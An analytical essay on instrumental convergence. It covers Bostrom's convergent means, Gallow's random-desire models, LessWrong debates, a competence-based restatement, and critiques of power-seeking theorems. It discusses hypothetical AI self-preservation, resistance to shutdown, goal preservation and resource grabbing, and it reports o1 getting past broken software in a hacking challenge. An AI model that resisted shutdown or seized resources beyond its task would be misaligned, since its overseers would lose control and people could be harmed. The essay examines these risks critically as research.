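# Instrumental convergence as a claim about general competence

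## What instrumental convergence claims, and why random goals do not establish it

Instrumental convergence is the claim that intelligent agents with very different goals would still pursue many of the same means, because some means, such as staying in existence or controlling resources, help with nearly any goal. Writers on artificial intelligence care about it because it seems to allow predictions about a machine whose goals nobody knows. These predictions are mostly unpleasant. For example, a machine that tries to survive and gather resources could come into conflict with people even if its only ultimate goal is to play chess.

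Instrumental convergence now comes in two versions. The older one, the goal-based thesis, holds that agents with a wide range of goals will tend to pursue the same means. The newer one, the competence-based thesis, holds that selecting a system for success at varied tasks, for instance by training, produces the same general skills whatever the system's goals are. Some defenders have moved to the newer version because the older one has proved hard to establish, at least without assumptions about which goals the agents have.

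Both versions rely on the distinction between final and instrumental goals. An agent pursues a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal as a means to another goal, as when a person saves money to visit a sister abroad.

### Omohundro's drives and Bostrom's five means

The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro made an early version of the claim in *The Basic AI Drives* (2007). He argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will have certain "drives", meaning tendencies that will be present unless somebody explicitly counteracts them. He expected such systems to model their own workings and improve themselves. They would also turn their goals into utility functions (numerical scores for outcomes) and protect those functions from tampering. Finally, they would guard themselves against harm, acquire resources and use them efficiently. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*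 (2016), Omohundro reduced the case for self-protection to an example about a chess robot. If the robot's goal is to play good chess, and it plays no chess while switched off, then it should try to stay switched on.

The nephew is right that the logic is easy. But the "should" in it is based on only one consideration, and much of the later argument is about what happens when others are added.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave instrumental convergence its name and standard form. His paper *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) defends two theses. According to the first, the orthogonality thesis, how intelligent an agent is puts almost no limit on what its final goals could be, where "intelligence" means skill at prediction, planning and reasoning from ends to means. A brilliant machine might care only about counting the grains of sand on Boracay. Taken alone, this thesis would make a superintelligent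 machine very hard to predict, since nobody could infer its goals from its intelligence. The second, the instrumental convergence thesis, would make it somewhat more predictable.

Bostrom listed five convergent means. The first is self-preservation, because an agent with a goal about the future can usually do more to achieve it if it still exists. The second is goal preservation, because an agent that keeps its present goal will continue to pursue it. Bostrom thought this was more basic than survival for software, which can copy itself or change bodies. The other three are cognitive enhancement, which improves the agent's decisions; better technology, which produces more of what the agent values from the same inputs; and acquiring resources, which supplies those inputs.

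Bostrom qualified all of these claims. An agent might rewrite its own final goals so that trading partners can trust it. An agent with reliable expert advice may have little use for more intelligence of its own. Bostrom's example from nature is the sea squirt larva, which attaches itself to a rock and then digests part of its brain. Obtaining new technology and learning to use it takes resources. Gathering resources may not be worth the effort for agents that have no easy way to do it or that face equally strong competitors.

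Bostrom therefore gives most weight to a special case, a superintelligence with no serious rivals. It could build self-copying probes that spread through space. After that initial effort, further resources would take less and less effort to acquire, so even a slight use for them would be reason enough to acquire them. Bostrom considers an agent that wants only to make 32 paperclips. After making them, it could use extra resources to check the count repeatedly, as long as no other action had a higher expected utility.

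Bostrom also objected to the word "drive" because it suggests an inner urge. He gave the example of filing a tax return, which is a fairly convergent instrumental goal for people in modern societies even though nobody has a drive to do it.

### Useful to have, or worth pursuing?

Bostrom's official formulation joins two claims with the word "implying". The first is that having the means on the list would raise the chances of success for a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations. The second is that many intelligent agents are therefore likely to pursue those means. In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow separates the two claims and denies that the second follows from the first. He remarks that being a billionaire might well help him achieve his ends, but he is still not at all likely to try to become one, because he does not value the wealth more than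 the time it would take to get it, and he would probably fail anyway.

Even if something would be useful to have, whether an agent will pursue it also depends on what pursuing it would take, how likely the agent is to succeed, and what else it could be doing. Gallow thinks that when people talk about what an AI "will be incentivised" to do, they defend the easier claim, that something would be useful to the AI, and then draw conclusions about how the AI will behave. Any argument that a superintelligence would endanger people depends on the claim about behaviour.

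Making the usefulness claim true by definition does not show that superintelligent machines will seek power. For example, if "power" means the ability to pursue one's ends effectively and without sacrificing anything, then power is useful to everyone. Gallow points out that the same is true of birthday candles if getting them requires no sacrifice, yet nobody infers that superintelligent machines will acquire them.

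Some people have replied to Gallow in conversation that the costs of gathering resources will be much lower for a superintelligence, so it will accept them where a human would not. He answers that a cost is just something the agent does not want, so anyone who assumes low costs has assumed something about the agent's desires, which orthogonality was supposed to forbid. This is only partly convincing. If an agent gathers resources by using up some of the same stock it means to spend on its goal, a more efficient method lowers the cost for every such agent, whatever its goal. Bostrom's probes are meant as an example. But Gallow can fairly insist that not every possible agent is like this, since some might dislike the gathering itself.

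The philosopher Nathaniel Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, doubts even that gathering vast resources "promotes" nearly every goal. He argues that, on the best probabilistic account, an act promotes a goal only relative to some alternative. Compared with having no resources, having vast resources promotes nearly every goal, but this is alarming only if an agent must choose between the two. It would be alarming if the same were true compared with having moderate resources, but it isn't true for many goals, such as buying a stick of gum at the corner shop.

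### Drawing desires at random

Gallow goes beyond the billionaire example and tests the claim about behaviour directly. He grants Bostrom that a superintelligent agent, whom he calls Sia, will have desires, and that unless someone designs them carefully, we should treat them as a random draw from all possible desires. He considers both assumptions open to doubt, since much technology performs tasks without wanting anything, and training Sia for a task might make her more likely to want to do it than to want something arbitrary. But if convergence is a fact about rationality itself, it should appear even when desires are drawn at random.

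The model has few parts. There is a finite collection of "worlds", each a complete way things might turn out. Sia's desires are a function D that gives every world W a number, higher the better that world satisfies her. Each act A available to her comes with probabilities P_A(W) for the worlds it might lead to. She is ideally rational, so she picks the act with the greatest expected utility:

EU(A) = Σ P_A(W) × D(W), summed over all worlds.

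"Random" then involves three assumptions. First, before learning anything about Sia, we expect every world to satisfy her equally well on average, and Gallow writes μ for this common average. Second, our uncertainty is symmetric around μ, so a world is as likely to exceed it by some amount as to fall short by the same amount. Third, the values she assigns to worlds are independent, so learning how much she likes some worlds gives us no information about how much she likes the others. The third assumption is strong, and most of the problems come from it.

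Another modeling choice is how much detail a world contains. In a "small world" decision, the worlds leave out at least which act Sia chose, so two acts can lead to the same world. In a "grand world" decision, they include it, so Sia can have desires about her own acts as well as their results. Suppose Sia can bring about any outcome for certain or choose a gamble over all of them. The gamble can never be strictly the best option if she cares only about the outcomes, but it can be if she may also care about how they come about, because she might enjoy not knowing what is coming. Gallow holds that real agents face grand-world decisions. A Sia who loves calculating digits of pi might prefer not to stop to rearrange humanity's atoms, and he does not want to rule that out by assumption.

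His first main result is that for any two acts with different expected consequences, even seizing the power grid and dancing, Sia's desires are exactly as likely to favour one as the other. The expected utility of act A minus that of act B is a sum of Sia's desire values for each world, weighted by the difference between the probabilities that the two acts give that world. These weights add up to zero, so the common average μ drops out. Each remaining term is symmetric around zero and independent of the others, so the sum is also symmetric around zero and is equally likely to be positive or negative.

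So no act has a better than even chance of being Sia's best option. To be best, an act has to beat every rival, and it has only an even chance of beating any particular one.

Equal odds in every pairing do not mean equal odds of coming out on top, though. Suppose we add that the desire values all follow the same bell curve (Gallow calls this sampling "normally"). Our uncertainty about the expected utility of A then has a spread proportional to

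‖P_A‖ = √(Σ P_A(W)²).

An act that leads to one world for certain scores 1 on this measure, while one that spreads its probability evenly over four worlds scores 1/2. A gamble averages over many of Sia's likes and dislikes, which partly cancel, so its expected utility tends to lie near the middle. A sure thing is more often very good or very bad. Sia picks only the best act, so a very bad act is no less likely to be chosen than one that falls just short of the best. Acts that leave less to chance are therefore chosen more often. In Gallow's illustration, three acts have about a 38, 33 and 29 per cent chance of being chosen.

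This is a weak kind of convergence, and it does not obviously point towards anything on Bostrom's list. Cognitive enhancement seems to leave more to chance, since Sia cannot know beforehand what she will choose once she is cleverer. A plan to get rid of people would depend on how they fought back, which is very hard to predict, even if a world without them would be more predictable. Gallow also warns that "likelier" does not mean "likely". If asked for a number between one and a billion, he is more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but he is very unlikely to say either.

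A last result for one-off decisions is that, in a grand-world decision with n acts, each act has a probability of at least 1/2^(n−1) of being the one Sia chooses. To be chosen, an act must beat each of the n − 1 others. It has an even chance against each, and beating some of them makes it no less likely to beat the rest. The minimum probability is 25 per cent with three acts, 12.5 per cent with four, and one in 512 with ten. It therefore does little to limit convergence when there are many acts, but it does mean that every act has some chance of being chosen when desires are random.

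### Waiting, and Russian roulette

The arguments that agents have reason to pursue survival and resources depend on there being later choices to prepare for, so Gallow turns from single choices to sequences of them. He considers two ways of being rational over time. A "resolute" agent picks the best complete plan at the outset and sticks to it. A "sophisticated" agent works backwards, predicting what she will want to do at each later point and choosing now based on that.

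His central example, "Take or Wait", is a game that offers a different prize each day. Sia may take it, which ends the game, or wait for the next. Suppose there are ten prizes, she has to take the last one if she reaches the tenth day, and she cares only about which prize she gets. If her ten desire values are independent draws from the same distribution, each prize is her favourite with probability 1/10. She takes the first prize only if it is her favourite, so she waits on day one with probability 9/10, whether she is a resolute or a sophisticated agent.

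That looks like a solid case of convergence. We know nothing about what Sia likes, yet we can predict her first move with 90 per cent confidence because nine of the ten plans begin the same way. This doesn't conflict with the result about pairs, since "take the first prize" and "wait, then take the second" are still equally likely to be the better plan.

A similar argument supports goal preservation. Suppose Sia can either keep her desires and choose later between outcomes a and b, or let someone change her desires so that she will certainly choose a. She may care about the change itself, so she has three values to compare: keeping her desires and getting a, keeping them and getting b, and changing them and getting a. She accepts the change only if the last value is the highest. Gallow concludes that she is more than 50 per cent likely to keep her desires, and that the probability is two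 in three if the three values come from the same distribution. Gallow finds goal preservation the most plausible item on Bostrom's list. He does not think it is universal, because he can describe an agent whose best way of getting a certain button pushed is to acquire a different goal.

A tendency to stay alive does not follow. Gallow imagines that Sia can either take a safe option, which ends the game with her alive, or play Russian roulette with a one-in-six chance of death. If she survives, she faces the same choice again. Nearly all the available plans start with pulling the trigger, because only that can lead to more choices. Suppose she may play up to nine rounds and is equally likely to settle on any of the ten plans (stop at once, stop after one round, and so on). She then plays the first round with probability 9/10, and by the end she is dead about half the time. The bias is towards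 acts that make further choices possible, but not necessarily certain.

Bostrom's argument for survival assumes that the agent has a goal for the future that it can advance by surviving. A random desire function need not contain such a goal. Worlds in which Sia is dead are assigned values at random in the same way as the others, so she loses nothing on average by dying. Omohundro's chess robot has a reason to stay switched on because its goal is to play chess, but a random choice among all functions from worlds to numbers does not favor goals that need the agent's continued work.

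Gallow concludes that the thesis has some truth in it but is mostly false, and that the biases he found at best weakly support the conclusion that a superintelligence would probably be a catastrophe. The bias towards more choices may not favour removing people. They could get in the way, but they also keep forcing other agents to make decisions, so a future without people might contain fewer decisions.

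### What the models leave out

In 2023, Gallow posted a draft of *Instrumental Convergence?* on LessWrong, a web forum where much of the debate about AI risk takes place. In the most serious reply, a commenter objected that none of the models contains an action corresponding to the means on Bostrom's list. A one-off decision gives Sia no chance to improve her position, and Take or Wait includes no technology or resources.

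The commenter described a richer environment that runs for a million time steps and whose state is a list of a thousand numbers. Sia can make small edits to these numbers. She can also take actions that represent gaining resources, better technology or greater intelligence, which give her more control over the state from then on. The commenter said that for the vast majority of random utility functions over whole histories, Sia will acquire these advantages early and use them afterwards.

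Gallow answered that he had set out to prove things about every decision Sia might face, so leaving out one particular scenario did not create a gap in the proofs. He had included the one-off cases to prepare for the sequential ones. He was not confident about what would happen in the million-step environment, because two of the biases he had described would have opposite effects there. More plans would begin with a power-gaining step, which favours such steps, but those plans might also leave more to chance, which would count against them. He remained sure only that any two complete plans are equally likely to be the better one.

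The commenter accepted this but said it missed the question. A plan made up of a million small edits is as likely to be preferred as one that first improves technology and then makes 999,999 edits that are ten times as large. But nearly all the *best* plans, across random desires, could still start by improving technology, which is what people mean by convergence. To remove Gallow's two biases, the commenter proposed making the environment fully predictable and keeping the number of available actions the same after the improvement.

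The commenter is right on the logical point, and Take or Wait already proves it. There too, neither of any two plans is more likely to be preferred to the other, yet the first move is 90 per cent predictable. The amended example, however, shows no convergence if the values of the histories are independent draws from one distribution. In a version where Sia has ten actions at every step, one of them "improve technology", and every sequence of actions produces its own history, each history is equally likely to be her favourite. A tenth of the histories begin with the improvement, so she begins that way with probability one in ten. Larger edits are worth having only if similar histories have similar values for her, so that small edits keep her among histories she likes about equally well and larger ones let her reach something much better. The example therefore needs a distribution over utility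 functions that violates Gallow's independence assumption, whereas the commenter had supposed that almost any widely spread distribution would do.

An earlier model, which did include actions that gain resources, shows the same dependence. *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) divides a universe into regions and gives an agent a pool of resources that determines what it can do in each. The agent scores only the final state of the universe, by adding up a score for every region. Extra resources can only widen its options, so they never hurt. The paper proves that if the agent does not care about a region, and can harvest it using uncommitted resources without any permanent loss, adding the harvest to its plan never leaves it worse off. The agent does better if the harvested resources make a better plan possible elsewhere. Being indifferent to the region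 where people live would therefore not stop the agent from harvesting it.

The proof is sound, but its conclusion depends heavily on its assumptions. It assumes that the agent doesn't care how it reaches the final state, and its condition about cost removes the consideration that keeps Gallow from trying to become a billionaire. Gallow counts this among the "small world" models, along with Alexander Turner's theorems on power-seeking. David Thorstad has disputed Turner's theorems on other grounds.

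Several readers of the draft thought independence was plainly unrealistic, since worlds that share most of their features ought to matter to an agent in similar ways. That seems correct for any agent anyone is likely to build. A machine that wants paperclips will value two worlds with the same number of paperclips about equally, whatever else differs between them. Gallow responded by asking for an alternative. He had picked the most natural distribution he could find, to be charitable to a thesis that is supposed to hold whatever the agent wants, and he thought anyone who preferred another should say which and why. This is a fair demand, and it is hard to meet from within the goal-based thesis, because a distribution that favours some desires over others needs a reason for doing so, and orthogonality gives no reason to favour any. One commenter who agreed with Gallow's conclusion but not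 his argument for it said that talk of "most goals" is arbitrary at best, and that the only relevant distribution is the one that the actual training of AI systems produces.

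## The restated thesis: shared skills instead of shared goals

Nobody can yet predict in much detail which goals training will give an AI system, so anyone who wants to base convergence on real training has a reason to start with skills, which are easier to predict. A developer who trains a system on thousands of different tasks may have no idea what it will end up wanting, if it wants anything. But the developer can be fairly confident that it will get better at whatever those tasks have in common. The competence-based thesis builds on this. Its defenders put it in different ways, but their arguments fit into five premises:

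1. Training and similar processes select AI systems for success at varied tasks.
2. These tasks share many subtasks.
3. Selection therefore favours skills that help with many tasks.
4. Planning, using resources and self-modelling are among these skills.
5. A system that has these skills tends to seek power.

"Selection" covers any process that keeps what performs well, including a developer's choice between two finished models. A subtask is a smaller problem that comes up while solving a larger one. For example, organising a conference and renovating a kitchen share the subtasks of putting steps in the right order and staying within a budget. Self-modelling means having an accurate picture of one's own abilities and limits, as when someone who is bad at mental arithmetic knows to use a calculator.

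Premises 1 to 4 include no assumptions about final goals. Suppose two systems come out of the same training with the same skills. One has the final goal of making paperclips, while the other has no final goal and carries out whatever request it receives. All four premises are true of both systems. Planning needs a target, but a request can supply one, just as a taxi driver can plan a route to any address without wanting to go there.

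Premise 5 is a separate step because it is about what a system will do with its skills, and the two systems could easily differ in that. A locksmith can open most of the front doors on her street, but her neighbours can infer very little from this about whether she will. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes a related point about reinforcement learning, in which developers adjust a system so that it earns more reward. Such training does not establish that the system tries to maximise reward once it is in use. Anyone who argues from the system's incentives therefore has to identify the criterion by which it decides, which premises 1 to 4 don't supply, and explain why that criterion is relevant to the system.

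### Who asserts which premises

*Instrumental convergence is what makes general intelligence possible* (2022), a LessWrong post by the pseudonymous author tailcalled, gives a compact version of the argument. tailcalled argues that general intelligence can exist only because real problems share subtasks. Otherwise every goal would need its own algorithm, and no system could be good at many things. (tailcalled appeals to the "no-free-lunch" theorems, and a commenter, Logan Zoellner, objected.) In this account, researchers do much of the selecting of algorithms, by looking for ones that do well on recurring problems. Gaining or keeping power is one such problem, since it is a step in a great many strategies, and tailcalled infers that just about any highly capable system will be good at getting power.

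Being good at getting power is an ability, so this inference belongs with premise 4. tailcalled argues for something like premise 5 on different grounds, saying that people *want* AI systems to seek power. An AI that can earn money on its own sounds a lot more useful than one that can't. tailcalled also bets that the Chinese police state would like an AI that can use manipulation to dissolve rebellious social networks. On this view, the difficulty is directing the power-seeking towards what people want, though another commenter, Erik Jenner, replied that people should also try to limit it.

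Usefulness gives premise 5 only limited support. It explains why developers would build a system that earns money when its owner asks it to, but it does not show that the system would keep earning after the owner told it to stop, or that it would earn anything for itself.

Another user, leogao, agreed with the post and added that advanced AI is dangerous for the same reason that it is useful. In leogao's view, the behaviour people want and the behaviour they fear come from the same kind of cognition, so engineers cannot simply remove one faulty module. leogao allowed that less general systems, which have proved surprisingly effective, might offer a way around this, but wouldn't bet on it. leogao thus endorsed the case for shared skills and explained why premise 5 would be troublesome if it were true, because nobody could remove the tendency by removing the skill, but gave no separate reason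 to believe that the tendency exists.

Other people on the forum start from planning instead of training. They expect most competent programs to reason backwards, from an outcome to the steps that would produce it, because a program that understands causes and effects can learn more from its data than one that looks up answers in a table. They argue that such a program could notice that gaining power would put many more outcomes within its reach, and could then easily choose one of those outcomes, however it makes decisions. They assert premise 4 for planning and treat premise 5 as a consequence. But unless a program chooses more or less blindly, the fact that many outcomes require power is no reason to expect it to choose one of them. The argument therefore relies on the same sort of random draw that caused trouble for the goal-based thesis.

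Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares assert all five premises. Their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) argues that superintelligent AI would be a deadly threat to humanity. In the online resources for its third chapter, "Learning to Want", they explain that an AI "wants" something in their sense if it behaves as though it does, whether or not it has feelings. Such an AI reliably steers the world towards certain outcomes, anticipating obstacles and adapting when circumstances change.

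*The Road to Wanting*, another part of the book's online supplement, explains why selection would produce such behaviour. It compares a driver who memorises turns ("sharp left at the gas station") with one who learns a street map and can plot routes between new places. The map is better because it still works when the task changes. In its terms, the driver with the map has a model of the world, a way of searching for plans, and something that evaluates outcomes.

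They think even a little of this flexibility helps, and they use wasps as an example. The entomologist Jean-Henri Fabre watched a digger wasp leave a cricket at the entrance to her burrow while she inspected the inside. When he moved the cricket a few inches away, the wasp dragged it back and inspected the burrow again. Fabre reported that he could repeat this forty times. In another colony of the same species, a wasp caught on after two or three repetitions and dragged the cricket straight in.

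The skill requires a part that evaluates outcomes, but each new task can reset that part, just as the driver with the map can accept any address as her destination. The evaluator could hold a final goal, but the skill doesn't require one. The argument about maps supports premises 3 and 4 well, but premise 5 much less.

*How could a machine end up with its own priorities?* gives the real example of o1, an OpenAI model that got past a broken piece of software to win a capture-the-flag challenge, an exercise in breaking into computer systems. It emphasises that OpenAI had trained o1 to solve generic puzzles, not to hack, and says that its "driven" behaviour came automatically. According to cipher, in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies review part 2*, the book describes tenacity as "a property of moves that win" rather than as a property of a mind. cipher thinks this is backwards, arguing that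 people read intent into winning moves after the fact, that o1 may have been lucky, and that nobody says a weather model on a supercomputer wants to win. Luck would be a poor explanation if models behaved like this regularly. But cipher also mentions that somebody had prompted o1 to hack the system, so the episode is at most evidence that persistence carries over from one kind of task to another, not that o1 had an aim of its own.

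Soares argues for premise 5 more directly in a separate post, *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting*. He claims that being able to complete long, difficult tasks is more or less the same fact as "wanting" things in the behavioural sense, because such tasks involve repeated obstacles and a system that is diverted by each one will not finish. He adds that the system's target need not be the one it was trained on. Evolution selected humans for passing on their genes, but they ended up wanting good meals and friends who admire them, and later invented birth control. On Soares's view, a system that has its own target and is excellent at getting past obstacles would treat an attempt to shut it down as another obstacle.

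Soares says he offers even less argument for the claim about targets than for the claim about wanting. Premise 5 depends heavily on the claim about targets, because a system whose only target is to do what its user currently wants has no reason to resist when the user wants it to stop. Soares's version is also less neutral about final goals than tailcalled's. tailcalled's argument for shared skills works even if the system wants nothing, whereas Yudkowsky and Soares think that training for success gives a system lasting wants and leave open what those wants are.

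### What the restatement answers

Gallow's critics said that his way of drawing desires at random was unrealistic, and he asked them for a better one. The competence-based thesis doesn't require one until premise 5, because premises 1 to 4 replace the probability distribution over possible goals with the tasks a system actually trains on. Developers know roughly what these tasks are and can check whether they share subtasks.

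The philosopher David Thorstad explains why this matters in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026). He mainly criticises a set of theorems by Alexander Turner and colleagues, who model an agent that moves between states and collects a reward in each. Suppose the agent can either enter a room, where it can keep moving between several states, or shut down for good. For any assignment of rewards to states, at least as many ways of reshuffling those rewards favour entering the room as favour shutting down. Turner and colleagues conclude that agents will tend to avoid shutdown.

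Thorstad replies that an agent acts on the values it has, and reshuffled versions of them matter only if it could easily have ended up with those instead. The model does not include learning or training, so it cannot show which values an agent could easily have had. Thorstad imagines that he values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. He does not find it plausible that the two values could easily have been swapped. If he could also blackmail or murder her, many more reshufflings would favour crime, but this would hardly make him more likely to commit one.

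Thorstad also shows that the count depends on how we define the states. Suppose we replace the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the agent can move around in but never leave. If Dreamland is big enough, the theorem now favours going there, and we could make agents safe by giving them access to it. A defender might answer that a sophisticated agent would see that the states in Dreamland are all much alike and value them similarly. Thorstad sympathises with this answer but points out that accepting it means giving up the counting that made shutdown look unattractive.

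Thorstad concludes that we need assumptions about an agent's learning capacities and training environment before we can use facts about most possible goals to predict its behavior. The competence-based thesis makes assumptions about training, but premises 1 to 4 describe how training affects an agent's skills, while Thorstad wants to know how it shapes the agent's values. One could accept all four premises and still agree with him that a superintelligent system, even with far from perfect training data, would reliably judge shutting itself down to be better than disempowering humanity. The first four premises therefore avoid the old problem, but the fifth still faces it.

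### Bostrom's list, item by item

Bostrom chose his five means by asking what would help an agent achieve its goals. Under the competence-based thesis, a means belongs on the list only if varied tasks reward a corresponding skill.

Cognitive enhancement remains part of the restated thesis in a modest form, because many tasks reward noticing what one doesn't know and finding it out. *Why does Sable end up thinking the way it does?* describes Sable, the fictional AI in the second part of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, as having acquired tendencies to pursue knowledge and skill during training. However, looking up a missing fact is very different from redesigning one's own mind, and ordinary tasks give a system little practice at redesigning itself. Better technology also remains in a modest form. Writing a small program to do a tedious calculation helps with many tasks, so selection should favour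 making and using tools, but this falls well short of the technological perfection that Bostrom had in mind.

Resources are a harder case to judge because it includes both using them and accumulating them. A task with a limited budget rewards a system for not wasting money, and never wasting a scarce resource is another of Sable's tendencies. Some tasks also reward getting more, such as an analysis that a system can finish only by finding extra computing time. Neither kind of task rewards keeping a stockpile after the work is done. In *The Resource Frame*, Eric Drexler argues that AI systems face no foundational selection pressure to acquire resources for their own use.

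Drexler makes the same point about self-preservation. Survival and reproduction organise every feature of a living organism, but an AI system faces no such pressure to keep itself running. He accepts that persistent knowledge and cumulative skills will be valuable for complex tasks, but he thinks they do not require a continuing "self" that tries to preserve itself. This seems right, but selection might still favour a limited kind of self-protection. A delivery robot that falls down the stairs fails its task, so training should teach it to avoid stairs. Training could even teach a system to avoid interruptions, if they led to failed tasks and lower scores. The result would be skill at lasting until the end of the job, which is narrower than the self-preservation Bostrom claims. Drexler also accepts that systems can learn survival-oriented behaviour from patterns in their training data, but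 that behaviour would come from the data and not from competence.

Goal preservation does worst, although Gallow's models support it more than any other item. Bostrom meant that an agent would protect its final goals from change, and varied tasks seem to reward nearly the opposite. Selection favours sticking to a target during a task, as Soares says, but a system that works on a tax return on Monday and a wedding speech on Tuesday has to drop Monday's goal completely.

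A commenter on Soares's post observed that many human goals behave like this too. People form and drop them without trying to preserve them. For example, someone might start an apple pie business when pies are profitable and close it when they aren't. Another person replied that most people run such businesses to serve much more persistent goals, like money or status. If so, the argument for goal preservation depends on a lasting final goal, which premises 1 to 4 do not provide. *Institutional AI* (2026) includes the same condition, associating attempts to avoid modification with systems whose objectives extend across updates to their own parameters.

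The list of skills also includes self-modelling and planning, which are not among Bostrom's five means. Omohundro included self-modelling among his drives, but neither author listed planning, presumably because both took it for granted that the agent could plan.

### Matrix multiplication

If so much of the list changes, a critic may suspect that the restated thesis is about something else. tailcalled makes this objection easy to raise by extending convergence from goals to algorithms. tailcalled counts multiplying large matrices, which is much of the work in a neural network, as convergent because it is useful for a great many tasks. Instrumental convergence in this sense is certainly real, and it is no reason for fear. A program that identifies birds and one that translates recipes may both multiply matrices without coming into conflict with anyone.

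tailcalled does not consider this a major shift. People already call computation and intelligence convergent goals, so why not algorithms too? But an agent that has computation as a goal does things to get more of it, such as renting servers, and other agents may want the same servers. Matrix multiplication is just part of how the agent works. It need not want to multiply matrices, any more than a person who wants lunch wants to secrete gastric acid.

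A commenter on Soares's post put the objection as a dilemma about chess programs. A chess program makes excellent long-term plans, but it won't do anything to stop you from flipping over the board. If it "wants" to win in Soares's sense, then we can't infer anything about a system's behaviour in the real world from the fact that it wants something. If it doesn't want to win, then a system can make long-term plans without wanting anything.

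Soares can accept the first option without giving up his argument. He had already said that chess programs show a type of wanting, and that they differ from more worrying systems only in degree. A chess program does not respond to a person flipping the board because its model of the world contains only the board. A system that trains on varied tasks has to model much more, including people and what they are likely to do next, so its plans can account for someone about to interfere. The chess program is harmless because its tasks are narrow, while premise 1 is about systems with varied tasks. This answers the suggestion that shared skills *must* be harmless, but it does not show that a system with a broader model would try to prevent the interference.

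The word "power" has a similar problem. In the comments on tailcalled's post, jacob_cannell suggested replacing "power-seeking" with "optionality-seeking", because someone who gives up some wealth to strengthen friendships also gains options but doesn't fit the usual stereotype of a power-seeker. leogao agreed that "power-seeking" was an unfortunate term but preferred "goal seeking". Another commenter noted that some people reserve "power-seeking" for acts like hacking into a data centre or deploying bioweapons. Premise 5 is easy to believe and not very alarming if power-seeking includes making friends. Under the narrower meaning it is alarming, but skill at planning and budgeting is not much evidence for it.

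The charge of changing the subject is therefore fair against anyone who concludes from premises 1 to 4 alone that instrumental convergence is true, because those premises are about competence and the original thesis was about what agents would pursue. It doesn't apply to someone who also defends premise 5 and uses "power" in the same sense as the older argument. They can drop matrix multiplication from the thesis without weakening it, but they still have to explain why a system that is good at getting power would try to get it.

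## Why training on varied tasks selects for shared skills

That question matters only if training produces general skills, and it might not. A system trained on a thousand tasks could learn a separate, unrelated trick for each. The no-free-lunch theorems show how much the choice of tasks determines whether it learns shared skills instead.

### No free lunch

According to these theorems, no learning method beats any other when averaged over all conceivable tasks. For example, suppose a learner sees two yes-or-no answers and has to guess the third. There are eight possible sequences of three answers, and each pair the learner could see is followed by "yes" in one sequence and "no" in another. Any rule the learner follows is therefore right in exactly four of the eight, whether it expects patterns to continue or to break.

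tailcalled gives the example of an arithmetic test. A program that answers "4" to "2+2" does well if each correct sum earns a point and badly if each correct sum loses one. The set of all conceivable tasks includes both tests, so they cancel out, but in real life people need correct sums much more often than incorrect ones. This is tailcalled's ground for saying that general intelligence depends on shared subtasks.

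The theorems support the weaker conclusion that if one method beats another over some range of tasks, the range must be lopsided in a way that suits the better method. Shared subtasks are one way a range can be lopsided, and we can count how much they save.

Suppose a developer trains a system on 100 tasks that each consist of five subtasks, all drawn from the same pool of 20. A system that learns every task separately has to learn 500 skills, while one that reuses its skills needs only 20. If no subtask recurs, there are 500 different subtasks and reuse saves nothing. Real tasks are presumably somewhere in between. If each task had two subtasks from the pool and three of its own, a system that reused skills would need 320 of them, and 300 of those would each help with only one task.

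Training would favour reuse because shared skills get more practice. The smaller number of skills doesn't by itself explain this, because developers reward success, not using fewer skills. A system with room for 500 skills could do just as well on all 100 tasks, but it would need more practice. In the original example, each subtask appears in 25 tasks on average. If the system attempts every task 100 times, a separate skill gets 100 rounds of practice and a shared one gets about 2,500, so the system that shares skills should be ahead until both have mastered everything.

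Reuse also helps with unfamiliar tasks. There are 15,504 ways to choose five different subtasks from 20. A system with the 20 shared skills could attempt any of these combinations, whereas one that learned each task separately has prepared for at most 100. This slightly overstates what the first system can do, since it also has to recognise which subtasks a new task contains and do them in a sensible order, though all the training tasks give it practice at that.

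### Simplicity or shared subtasks?

In a comment on tailcalled's post, Logan Zoellner argued that general intelligence is possible because of simplicity, not common subgoals. On this view, the no-free-lunch theorems apply only to a world with no patterns. Our world has patterns, so it helps to try simple hypotheses first. Zoellner mentioned AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every computable hypothesis about its surroundings and gives more weight to the simpler ones.

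Zoellner gave the example of searching, on an idealised computer, for an algorithm that is good at both playing Go and factoring large numbers. There are no resources to acquire, and the two tasks share no subgoals. Even so, Zoellner said, a search that assumes simplicity will do better than one that samples all the possible Go-playing and factoring algorithms and keeps the best.

tailcalled replied that having no patterns is mostly another way of having no common tasks. Go programs reduce every game to a 19 by 19 grid, and they can learn patterns such as "ladders" that come up in many different positions. None of this helps with factoring, and programmers do in fact use different algorithms for the two tasks, though both benefit from plenty of computing power. tailcalled also thought that AIXI would lose to a program that first works out which task it has and then runs the right algorithm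 for it.

The two positions are closer than they look. A world with simple regularities will keep producing the same subproblems, so simplicity may be the reason tasks share subtasks. Trying simple hypotheses first is also a skill that helps with many tasks. But the example is a problem for premise 4, the claim that planning, using resources and self-modelling are among the shared skills. Go and factoring could share a way of learning without sharing any of those skills. And tailcalled's winning program is only two specialised programs and a switch between them, so a system can succeed at different tasks with almost no shared skill.

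### What competent agents must know

Some researchers at Google DeepMind have tried to prove that any sufficiently competent agent must have a model of its environment. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that people use the term "world model" for many things, including video generators and learned simulators. In these proofs, it means a set of approximately correct probabilities for what happens in the environment.

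A well-known precursor of this idea is the "good regulator" theorem of 1970. As Richens and Everitt (2024) point out in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, the theorem shows only that some optimal controller responds to each state of the system in a fixed way, and the response could be the same every time. For example, if a greenhouse is always too cold, a heater that is permanently on might control it perfectly. The theorem therefore doesn't show that anything that controls a system well must have a model of it, though people often read it that way.

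Richens and Everitt proved a stronger result about agents that can cope with changes in their environment. An agent's "regret" is how far its expected utility falls short of the best possible. For almost all decision problems of the type they studied, if an agent's regret stays low under a large set of changes, an observer can use its choices alone to reconstruct an approximate causal model of everything that affects its utility. A causal model includes what would happen if someone intervened, as well as which things tend to occur together. When regret is small, the model's error grows in proportion to it, and an optimal agent's choices give the exact model.

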